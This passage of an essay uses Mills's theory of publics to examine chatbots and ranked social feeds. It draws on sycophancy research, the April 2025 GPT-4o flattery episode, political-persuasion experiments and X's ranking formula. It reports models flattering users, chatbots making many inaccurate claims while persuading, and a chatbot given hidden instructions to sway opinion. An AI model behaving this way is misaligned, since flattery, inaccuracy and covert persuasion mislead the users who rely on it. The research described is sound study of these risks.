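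An objection can be effective even if the chatbot keeps its claim about landlords. If the chatbot answers with evidence the user had not seen, the user has had a real exchange. Mills counted debate as controversy with other people and thinking as controversy with oneself. He wrote that the man in the mass went through life with an "echoing monologue" instead of reflection, and a chatbot that agrees with whatever the user writes adds to that monologue.

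A chatbot's concession, even a well-reasoned one, reaches only the user who objected, whereas an objection at a town meeting reaches everyone who heard the original claim. The next person to ask the chatbot about rent control will therefore probably read much the same account as before. The user's reply can change what other people read only if it is kept after the conversation ends.

### The user's later conversations

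Many chatbots can carry information from one conversation into the next. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory developed. From April 2024, users could ask ChatGPT to remember a detail, such as a trip to Singapore in July. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that picks out information from past chats and updates it as time passes. The 2026 version shows users a summary they can correct. According to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, ChatGPT does not remember every detail of past chats, and users can switch the memory off.

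The software might reduce the user's objection about rent control to a note that the user is a tenant who favours rent control. When the user next asks about housing, the software can add that note to the text the model answers from. Because the note records facts about the user but not the argument about landlords and tenants, the model may fit its answers to the user's opinion without addressing the reason for it.

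*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this with real conversations. Thirty-eight American college students used a study chatbot for two weeks, and the researchers then asked five models for personal advice with and without each student's history. A short profile of the user, like those that memory features produce, increased overly agreeable advice by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. The profile made no significant difference in Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1, so memory does not necessarily lead to flattery.

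The students also rated how closely two models' explanations of political topics reflected their own views. The explanations moved towards a student's views only when the model could infer them, and the shift was about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Mills thought people mostly chose media whose views they already shared. A chatbot with memory can make some of that choice for its users, and they may not notice.

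Later work on more models has found similar results. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before a question and found that inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports more sycophancy with memory systems than with models that reread the old chats. Much of the increase arose when the software extracted its notes from the chats. This fits the idea that a note records the user's opinion without the argument around it.

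### Other people's conversations

A user's reply can reach other users if the company trains its next model on it. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* says the company may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on. Users can also rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the company can use those ratings in training too.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this part of post-training. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and the training software scores them with a set of reward signals. These can measure, for example, whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like that kind of response. The software then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The company chooses the relative weights of the signals, and these weights shape how the model behaves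 for everyone.

At this level, the user's reasons are mostly lost. A thumbs-down on the rent control answer could mean that it was false, one-sided, too long or unwelcome. It also has little effect by itself, since changing one of a million equally weighted ratings moves the average by a millionth of the scale. The result is closer to an audience survey than to a discussion, because users do not hear one another's objections and nobody has to answer them.

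Ratings might also teach a model to flatter, if people reward answers that agree with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for this preference in three collections of human choices between answers. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three, the most common result was that both answers were equally agreeable, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

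The three collections differed more sharply on false claims. When a user made a false claim about a moral or personal matter, voters on Chatbot Arena, a website open to any visitor, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. Raters in Community Alignment, whose organisers recruited people in five countries to study differing values, favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. How much ratings encourage flattery therefore depends on who gives them and what the company asks.

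### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI learned how ratings could affect a model's behaviour when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. It began releasing the new version on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By Sunday the company had decided something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

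OpenAI published two explanations. The first and shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It adds that a single default personality could not suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

The second account, of 2 May, describes the training. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and data freshness. Each change had looked useful by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger. The company called this an early assessment and did not report an experiment that isolated the ratings, so the two accounts don't show how much of the flattery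 the ratings caused.

Users' approval also led OpenAI to launch the update. The company had tried the new model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to weigh against the good results. It later said that launching the update was the wrong decision.

Users thus had a real effect at the third level, but through ratings rather than arguments. Each rating recorded whether one person liked one answer, and training used the combined ratings to shape how the chatbot spoke to hundreds of millions of people. The complaints that followed the launch were closer to answering back. OpenAI watched user feedback over the weekend and afterwards thanked everyone who had spoken up. The correction came within days, which is fast for a mass medium, but it depended on huge numbers of people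 being able to see the fault at once. A user who objects to one paragraph about rent control doesn't have those numbers behind them.

OpenAI promised to make sycophancy a reason to block future launches, but in tests by Tang and colleagues, its later models still gave in under prolonged pressure. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark of ten-turn conversations, notes that researchers have not yet established a way to fix sycophancy during training, since even carefully filtered training data can produce it.

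### The company's written rules

OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. A change to the Spec could affect every conversation, including those of people who have never objected to anything. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the Spec has evolved partly in response to public feedback. To change the Spec, the complaint about rent control would have to become a general instruction, perhaps that answers about disputed policies should describe who gains as well as who loses.

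OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to get such instructions from the public. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and the participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

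Researchers and a reasoning model then turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which went to OpenAI's internal reviewers. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. Unlike thumbs-up ratings, this process took people's reasons into account. Participants could respond to the model's sample answers, but OpenAI had chosen the prompts and acknowledged that it never asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

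### One-sided intimacy

In 1956, the year Mills published *The Power Elite*, Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl described how radio, television and film gave audiences the illusion of a face-to-face relationship with a performer, which they called a para-social relationship. They considered the intimacy an illusion because the relationship is "inevitably one-sided" and "reciprocity between the two can only be suggested", as quoted in *Parasocial relationships, ‘stans’, and ‘try guys’*. A presenter could look into the camera and speak warmly to "you", but nothing a viewer said at home could change what the presenter said next. Mills's radio politician relied on the same effect when he used personal touches.

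AURA Lab's *Parasocial interaction* points out that live streaming lets performers reply to some extent, because viewers can type into a chat while the performer talks. But a performer with thousands of viewers can answer only a few of them.

A chatbot can answer every user. Its answer depends on what the user has just said, and if it has memory, it may also depend on what the user said last month. Horton and Wohl's main reason for calling the relationship between performer and audience one-sided therefore doesn't hold within a conversation with a chatbot. The relationship is still one-sided in that the company sets its terms. In April 2025, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT talked to its hundreds of millions of users without announcing the change in advance, then reversed it a few days later. When OpenAI later withdrew GPT-4o, some users were attached enough to campaign for it. Their replies had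 shaped their conversations with it but gave them no say over whether OpenAI kept it.

### Speaking without reprisal

A chatbot seems to meet Mills's condition of no reprisals, since it cannot snub a user at work or repeat a remark to the neighbours. If people speak more freely to a chatbot for this reason, they might use it to try out objections they would not raise in front of others.

Some evidence suggests that people are fairly open with chatbots. OpenAI wrote after the GPT-4o episode that people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than a year earlier. Students in Jain and colleagues' study could delete any exchange they did not want the researchers to keep, and six of them deleted a total of 14 out of roughly 3,400 queries. Neither finding shows that freedom from judgement was the reason. People may consult a chatbot because it is free and available at any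 hour, and the students knew that the researchers would keep individual queries confidential. To isolate the reason, researchers would have to compare what people tell the same interviewer when they believe it is a program and when they believe a person is behind it.

A public needs people who will say that an argument is wrong, and being contradicted in this way is not a reprisal. A sycophantic chatbot spares its users contradiction as well as ridicule. Users can still face some outside risk even with no neighbours present, since the company may keep a record of the conversation.

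A reply to a chatbot is weak because other people don't hear it, and much of its safety comes from the same fact. The shopkeeper who attacked the employer at the town meeting risked losing customers because the employer and the neighbours were in the room. Typing the same attack into a chatbot will probably do the shopkeeper no harm, but none of the neighbours will hear the argument.

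## Whether talking back protects people from persuasion

A chatbot user has no neighbours listening, but the chatbot can argue back, and it may have been instructed to take a side. Mills gave a reason to think that such a persuader would have more trouble with people who can reply than with people who can only listen. This reason comes from his account in *The Power Elite* of how advertisers and publicity experts lost faith in the mass media.

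Mills wrote that opinion managers in the 1920s believed words could win wars or sell soap, and that only cost limited how much opinion they could deliver. Then audiences grew distrustful because they remembered wartime lies, and the media made so many exaggerated claims that the messages cancelled one another out. The managers adopted a new slogan, "Mass Persuasion Is Not Enough", and planned to reach people through trusted daily associates while concealing their own part in it. Mills called this "personal" persuasion, presumably putting the word in quotation marks because the influence still came from an office.

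The managers needed the new method because primary publics resisted media messages. They tried to get people to pass on the managers' views in everyday conversation.

A chatbot doesn't need the relay network, because it talks with each person directly and argues for whatever its company or campaign has instructed it to. Users can object, but they do so without the other people whose discussion made Mills's primary publics hard to manage. Experiments with chatbots therefore test whether being able to reply protects people who are alone with the persuader.

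### A conversation compared with a written message

The most direct test is to give some people an argument to read and let others argue with its source. If replying protects people, those who can reply should change their minds less.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, made this comparison as part of three experiments with a combined sample of 76,977 British adults. The experiments covered 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position, and then rated the statements again. Conversations could last two to ten turns, and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average opinion between these participants and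 a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

Other participants only read a 200-word persuasive message by the same model, and they changed their minds less than the people who could answer back. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points further than its message did (41% more), and a conversation with GPT-4.5 moved it 3.60 points further (52% more). These figures imply that a message moved people about 7 points and a conversation 10 or 11.

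A month after people talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's persuasive effect remained.

A nine-minute conversation also contains more argument than a 200-word message, so the comparison doesn't prove that replying itself made people easier to persuade. In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed most of that difference by presenting the same five arguments and facts about recycling or public transport in an essay, a chat or a text-based game. The chat got the best ratings and raised the importance people gave to the topic. But few people strongly oppose recycling, and people can consider a topic more important without changing their position on it.

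Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither of two kinds of conversation with GPT-4 clearly persuaded people more than a general message did. In May 2024 they ran two experiments in the United States, with 1,862 participants on immigration and 1,819 on how schools should handle controversial subjects. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view in one of four ways: a general message, a message tailored to the participant, a six-turn conversation full of arguments, or a six-turn "motivational interview" that drew out the participant's own experiences and doubts. Most of these treatments moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points.

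The two results conflict less than they seem to. Argyle and colleagues designed their American experiments to detect differences of 2 points or more. If conversation makes the model 41% to 52% more persuasive, as in the British experiments, it would add only 1.0 to 2.1 points to effects of 2.5 to 4 points, and the American experiments could easily have missed that. Argyle and colleagues also used an older model, required exactly six turns, and asked the model to mimic how ordinary citizens persuade one another. Neither team found that arguing with the model made people more resistant than reading its message did.

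The motivational interview was the weakest of the four treatments and had no significant effect on opinions about immigration. Participants did more of the talking in it than in any other treatment, so its weak effect fits Mills's expectation to some extent. But the effect may instead have been weak because the model offered no new information and worked with whatever the participant brought up.

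Argyle and colleagues also asked participants whether people on the other side were reasonable and deserved respect. Participants' policy views had moved towards those of their opponents, but their opinion of the opponents rose significantly only after the two kinds of conversation about schools, where the model often argued for tolerance.

### Who can make a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the size of the models, their training, their instructions and what they knew about the participant.

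| Change | Added persuasion, in percentage points | Who can make the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 | Large developers |
| A later version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 | OpenAI |
| Software that selects the most persuasive of several possible replies (open models) | 2.3 | Anyone able to train and run such software |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | Whoever writes the instructions |
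| Information about the user | 0.4 | Whoever holds the information |

The two versions of GPT-4o dated from August 2024 and March 2025 and were probably about the same size. The researchers could not see how OpenAI trained either one, so the later version may have become more persuasive as a side effect of training for something else.

The researchers built the reply-selecting software themselves. They first trained a model on 56,283 persuasive conversations to predict how far each reply would shift a person's opinion. At each turn of a new conversation, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Training a model simply to imitate successful conversations did not make it significantly more persuasive.

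Giving the models information about participants made them only slightly more persuasive, although Mills's opinion managers believed they had to study "the full context and lives of the people to be managed". Some models received a participant's initial opinion and written reasons for it, and some also received details such as age, education and party. This information added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1 point. Argyle and colleagues likewise found that tailored messages did no better than general ones.

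Other researchers disagree about personalisation. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that tailored messages have worked in a variety of settings and that most scholars accept that they are powerful. The personal information in the British experiments also came from a short survey. A chatbot that has built up a memory of someone over months could know far more, but these experiments didn't test that.

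If the British results hold, keeping their age and party private does little to protect users. Post-training and prompts matter more, and users normally can't see or change either. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, ask who controls this capacity to persuade. Companies largely control it for the popular chatbots, through central tuning. But the reply-selecting software raised the effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign or a foreign government could run a model of that size on modest equipment without any large company's permission.

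### Persuasion by facts, some of them false

Hackenburg and colleagues gave models one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values, listen at length before arguing, or simply be as persuasive as possible. The instruction to present facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the baseline instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to moral values and listening first both did worse than that baseline.

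Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers estimate that the number of claims accounts for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion among all the conditions they tested.

Models can produce claims very quickly, which might give them an advantage over people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which people chatted with either a human persuader or an AI without being told which. The experimenters disabled copying and pasting, so the human persuaders had to write each message during the conversation. The AI was more persuasive than the experts. Participants could answer back just as easily in both cases, so the AI's advantage must have come from what it wrote or how fast it wrote it.

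The claims were often wrong. In the British experiments, a search-enabled model checked 466,769 of them and rated 81% as more accurate than not. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate.

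The researchers also looked at the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be the most persuasive. These moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The chatbots made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. That is six or seven false claims, compared with about one in the average conversation. To reply effectively, a participant would have had to spot those six or seven within a few minutes.

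False claims did not seem to persuade better than true ones. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, its accuracy fell a little further, but its persuasiveness did not significantly change. David Rand, a senior author of the study, says in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that a model runs out of accurate evidence and "has to start grasping at straws". On this account, the demand for more claims causes the errors, which would persist even if nobody intended to deceive.

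### Chatbots that campaign for a candidate

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for real candidates. In the United States, 2,306 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with about 1,500 and 2,100 people. They instructed the chatbots to be respectful, use facts, and acknowledge what the voter thought.

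Vargiu and Nai report that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale in the American experiment. They estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. About a third of the chatbot's effect remained after a month. People who had opposed the chatbot's candidate shifted more. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that Trump supporters moved almost 4 points towards Harris, and that opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points.

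Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. Americans who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than those who talked with the pro-Trump one. The gaps were 8.4 and 9.8 points for the Canadian candidates, Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre, and 9.5 and 6.3 points for the two Polish candidates. Each gap combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates, so it overstates the effect of one. Canadians were 5.0 points more likely to choose Carney after talking with the pro-Carney chatbot than before, and 7.2 points more likely to choose Poilievre after talking with the pro-Poilievre one.

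Factual information was also among the best predictors of success when the researchers compared 27 tactics in the chatbots' messages. That evidence is only correlational, as the referees noted in their published reports, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025). The Canadian experiment gives better evidence, because the researchers told some chatbots to avoid facts. With that instruction, the pro-Poilievre chatbot gained him 2.5 points instead of 7.2, but the pro-Carney chatbot's effect did not drop significantly.

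In all three countries, the chatbots supporting the candidate further to the right made more inaccurate claims. At a public meeting, someone from the other party would probably have challenged some of these claims. Each participant had to notice the errors alone and had three messages in which to object.

The largest shift occurred among about 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. Most voters had heard a great deal about Harris and Trump but probably much less about psychedelics. Scientific American also reports that people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade. Both findings suggest that the chance to reply protects people mainly when they already know enough to use it.

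### When a change of mind is an improvement

These experiments count every change of opinion as persuasion, but a public is supposed to change its mind when it hears good reasons. The political scientist Ethan Porter told Scientific American that the results contradict the more pessimistic accounts of voters, because people did not reject facts that went against their beliefs. The philosopher Adina Roskies also welcomed this but added that people are swayed by apparent facts "regardless of their accuracy".

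Chatbots can use the same ability to correct false beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2024 study in *Science* by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and Rand, who reported that dialogues with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. A believer may know dozens of details that a leaflet would never cover, and a chatbot can respond to each one. But language models have also convinced people of conspiracies, according to research cited in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

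Chatbots might also inform people without trying to persuade them, though a pleasant conversation is a poor sign of learning. When Alavi and colleagues quizzed participants the day after the session, those who had played the game remembered more than those who had read the essay, but thought they had learned less. Longer sessions and wordier replies were associated more with a better impression of the experience than with actual learning. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that self-reported learning predicted how far attitudes changed, but not behaviour such as signing petitions. If people also misjudge what they have learned from political chats, they may change their minds because they feel informed.

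The amount of persuasion therefore can't show whether people are acting as a public. Mills's distinction between two kinds of competition is more useful. In a primary public, opinions compete "between people holding views in the service of their interests and their reasoning". In a mass society, any competition is between the manipulators and the people receiving their propaganda. A conversation with a chatbot that argues for one side is of the second kind, even if every claim is true and the user has a fair chance to object, because the user has to supply all the opposition. A chatbot that corrects a false belief also holds all the evidence, but it at least moves the user towards what an open debate would probably have established.

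### Suggestions in the user's own writing

A system can influence opinion without arguing with anyone. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. A separate group of 500 judges assessed the opinions in the posts, and the writers completed a survey of their own attitudes. The assistant's slant affected both what people wrote and what they said they believed afterwards.

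The writers were free to ignore the assistant's suggestions, and *Reactive Writers* (2026) helps explain why this did not protect them. It describes how people writing with an AI assistant shift from composing their own ideas to reacting to suggested ones. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant chose which ideas they saw. Someone who thinks that social media both connects friends and spreads rumours can honestly accept a sentence about friends each time one appears, and end up with a post that never mentions rumours.

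The paper compares this with agenda-setting, the long-studied influence of news organisations on which subjects the public considers important. By its own account, its evidence is not strictly causal, and its conclusions apply most clearly to assistants that offer opinionated suggestions. Jakesch and colleagues also introduced the slant deliberately, so neither study shows how slanted ordinary commercial assistants are.

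Mills's second criterion, whether people can answer back, is harder to apply to writing assistants. An assistant appears to do well on it because users can reject any suggestion instantly and with full effect, but they can't answer arguments that the assistant leaves out. The resulting post also enters public discussion under the user's name. Mills wrote that manipulators usually try to make it appear that the people "really made the decision". Users of a slanted writing assistant do make each decision, but they choose from a selection that someone else arranged.

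### Persuasion in ordinary use

Nearly all participants in these experiments were paid. In the British ones, they could collect their fee after two turns but usually continued to seven, so they seem to have found the conversations interesting. But they were already taking a survey about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this the most important limit on their results, since people with other things to do may not sustain long, demanding political discussions with a chatbot. Vargiu and Nai add that voters outside an experiment hear many opposing messages and can avoid any source they dislike.

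Some evidence suggests that people would avoid attempts to persuade them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) found that, in the United States and Britain, campaign outreach intended to persuade made people feel that their freedom was under greater threat and more inclined to avoid the campaign in future. The experiments mostly discouraged people from leaving the conversation, which is also a kind of reply.

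Outside politics, *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) tried chatbots on people who had posted toxic comments online. These users were willing to talk, but that did not guarantee any change. Some conversations led to reflection, but the paper describes the overall evidence as mixed.

Most of the persuaders were also open about their purpose. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them. The results are more striking because people changed their minds despite having a warning and a chance to reply. But such experiments don't cover manipulation in Mills's sense, which depends on secrecy.

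*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which participants spent eight weeks using a chatbot with hidden instructions to influence their opinion of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The researchers chose this issue partly because many everyday subjects could lead to it. They estimated that the hidden persuasion would change about 1% of votes on a basic income proposal, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In a separate survey experiment, the estimate was 21% for a single conversation that openly argued against the participant's view.

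The hidden version was probably weak because the persuader had to wait for a suitable moment while people asked about other things, not because it was secret. The open conversation was about basic income from start to finish. Users who change the subject, or never raise it, give a persuader few chances to persuade them. This may protect them better than a chance to object, though it would not help on an issue they bring to the chatbot themselves, such as how to vote.

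One experiment on one issue isn't enough to establish how much influence chatbots have in daily life. Given its margin of error, the effect could be anywhere from a loss of 1.6 percentage points to a gain of 3.7. A gain near the top of that range would be several times the effect Vargiu and Nai attribute to political advertising, and the voters would not know that anyone had tried to persuade them.

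## Who gets heard in a ranked feed

On a ranked feed, unlike with a chatbot, people can argue with each other. Whether others read a reply depends on software that picks a few dozen posts for each user out of thousands.

### How X chooses posts

X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest large platform to examine because it publishes much of the code behind its main feed, For You. According to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), the most informative release came on 13 August 2026, when X added the weights it uses in practice.

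According to documentation that X (2026) issued with an earlier version of the code, the software gathers candidate posts when a user opens the app. One component supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another searches everyone else's posts for those that resemble what the user has reacted to before. The software then drops duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

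Next, a model predicts how likely this user is to react to each remaining post in various ways, such as liking it, replying to it, following its author or reporting it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p is the chance of a given reaction and w is the weight X gives it. Likes, replies and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones.

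JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August code, counts about sixty predictions for each post and describes several adjustments the software makes after adding them up. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third post keeps 43.75%, so that one person cannot fill the feed. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%, as do replies from accounts the user follows. The software selects 50 posts from a few thousand candidates and shows about 35 of them after a final safety check.

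### Two replies to one post

Suppose a city councillor posts that the city should cap rents, and two people Dana follows reply. Ann gives figures from a housing survey. Bob writes that only an idiot would believe a politician about rents. The table uses X's August 2026 weights for three reactions and invented probabilities that Dana will react in each way.

| Dana's possible reaction | Weight | Chance for Ann's reply | Adds to Ann's score | Chance for Bob's reply | Adds to Bob's score |
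|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.200 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.043 | 0.2% | −0.086 |
| Total | | | 0.057 | | 0.134 |

Bob's reply scores more than twice as high as Ann's, although Dana is less than half as likely to like it. The discount on replies reduces both scores equally, so their order doesn't change. According to JOPR, X keeps only the highest-scoring branch of a conversation in the feed, so Dana sees only Bob's reply there. Ann answered the councillor at once and nobody stopped her, but Dana will see Ann's answer only if she opens the thread.

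The result depends on w, the weight for replies. Ann's total is 0.0068 + 0.01w and Bob's is −0.0664 + 0.04w, so the two are equal when w is 2.44. At any lower weight, Dana would see Ann's reply, even though neither the replies nor Dana's interests had changed.

These weights multiply the chance that one particular viewer will react. A report has a weight of −234 and a like has a weight of 0.5. The average chance of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so without a very large weight, reports would hardly affect the ranking. People easily misread the weights as the value of actual likes and reports, and a claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). Antipov notes that X's developers added a correction to the code the next day.

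X also changes the weights often. Mick, a user who reads each release with an AI assistant, reported in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by early December 2026 the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" had moved to −55.72. Bob's reply would still win with those values if the ordinary reply weight remained 5. But X had also introduced a label for posts that fish for replies, and according to its description, predicted replies to such posts do not count. With that label, Bob's score would fall below zero and Dana would see Ann's reply. Mick could not confirm that X had turned on the last switch the rule needs.

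Another change might favour Ann. In October 2026, Elon Musk, X's owner, said the company was developing models that better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*, 2026). How the change will affect users' feeds remains uncertain.

Even with every weight public, outsiders can check only part of the formula, because a neural network produces the probabilities. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, one researcher argues that decisions have moved into networks that even the company's engineers don't fully understand. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, the computational social scientist Gregor Wiedemann recalls that an older version of the code openly showed a preference for Musk's own posts. Such a preference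 would be much harder to find in a trained model than in a line of code.

### How Facebook does it

Facebook follows a similar procedure for posts from a user's friends, groups and followed pages. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* (2026) describes a small model that selects about 500 posts and larger models that then make predictions about them. The software combines the predictions into a relevance score and puts the posts in order. It adds suggested posts and advertisements separately. Users can switch to a tab that shows the newest posts first.

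In a longer account, Meta mentions more than 100 prediction models. Some estimate whether the user will comment and whether a post will start a back-and-forth discussion. Others use surveys of whether people found a post worth their time. Meta says each prediction's influence varies from person to person but does not list the weights, so nobody outside the company can redo Ann and Bob's calculation for Facebook.

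### Counting writers and counting hearers

In a 2022 essay, *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation of the Political Public Sphere*, Habermas argued that printing had made everyone a potential reader and that digital platforms now make everyone a potential author. He noted that it took a long time until everybody could read, and expected that people would have to learn the role of author too.

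Most social media users post very little. The Pew Research Center found that the most active quarter of American adults on Twitter wrote 97% of all tweets by American adults in 2021. Its 2024 study of American adults on TikTok found that the most active quarter had posted 98% of the public videos.

These figures count less against feeds on Mills's first criterion than they seem to. A fifth of the people also did all the talking at the imaginary town meeting, but everyone in the hall heard them. On a feed, one post may reach millions of people and another nobody, and a count of authors doesn't measure this difference.

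A better count would weight each author by their share of the audience's attention. Economists measure market concentration in a similar way. They square each firm's share of sales and add the squares. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equal-sized firms that would make a market just as concentrated. Suppose 51 accounts post about rent control, one gets half of all views, and the other 50 get 1% each. The sum is 0.25 + 50 × 0.0001 = 0.255, so the 51 authors count as about four. This measure suits Mills's comparison of public opinion with a free market.

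*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) recorded the first 100 posts that several hundred Americans would see in each of X's two feeds in 2023, one ranked and one chronological. The median post had 933 likes in the ranked feed and 40 in the chronological feed. Part of this gap must come from age, since the chronological feed shows the newest posts first and they have had little time to collect likes. Still, the ranked feed sends readers towards posts that many people have already noticed.

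The two feeds also favoured different kinds of author. News organisations supplied 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11.3% in the ranked one. Their places went to entertainment accounts, which rose from 42.4% to 51.6%, and political activists, who rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. Mills regarded the dominance of formal media as the mark of a mass society, so a smaller share for news organisations could be a step towards a public, but ranking did not give their places to ordinary people.

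A chronological feed is also biased, towards whoever posts most. An account that posts fifty times a day takes fifty places in its followers' feeds, which X prevents by penalising repeated authors. X's software can also lift a little-known author's post to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place. In August, authors with fewer than 1,000 followers were eligible. Mick puts the December limit at 50,000 and adds that X now tries these posts only on people who read the language they are written in. A company can therefore use ranking to widen the range of authors who get heard as well as to narrow it.

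### Answering in front of the same audience

Replies on a feed are nearly as fast as replies at a meeting, and other people can see them, unlike replies to a chatbot. But it is hard to get them to the people who read the original claim. According to Mick, when For You shows users posts from accounts they do not follow, it shows only original posts, not replies. So the councillor's post can reach a million strangers through the feed, while a rebuttal by someone they don't follow reaches only those who open the thread.

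The order of replies matters within a thread too. X announced in July 2026 that it would give more prominence to replies from people the reader already follows (Moon, 2026, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*). This should help friends talk to one another, but it probably also pushes a stranger's objection further down. X's model also scores every candidate post separately, so a convincing rebuttal among the candidates does not lower the score of the post it rebuts.

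Objecting to posts may even bring a user more of them. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study of 715 X users who completed a survey of their personal values. The study compared the posts in each user's For You feed with those from accounts the user followed. The ranking was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values. According to 404 Media, replies made up just 6.8% of the users' interactions, but they were how people dealt with posts they disagreed with. Ziv Epstein, the study's first author, sees some evidence that X's algorithm learns more from replies than from common reactions such as likes.

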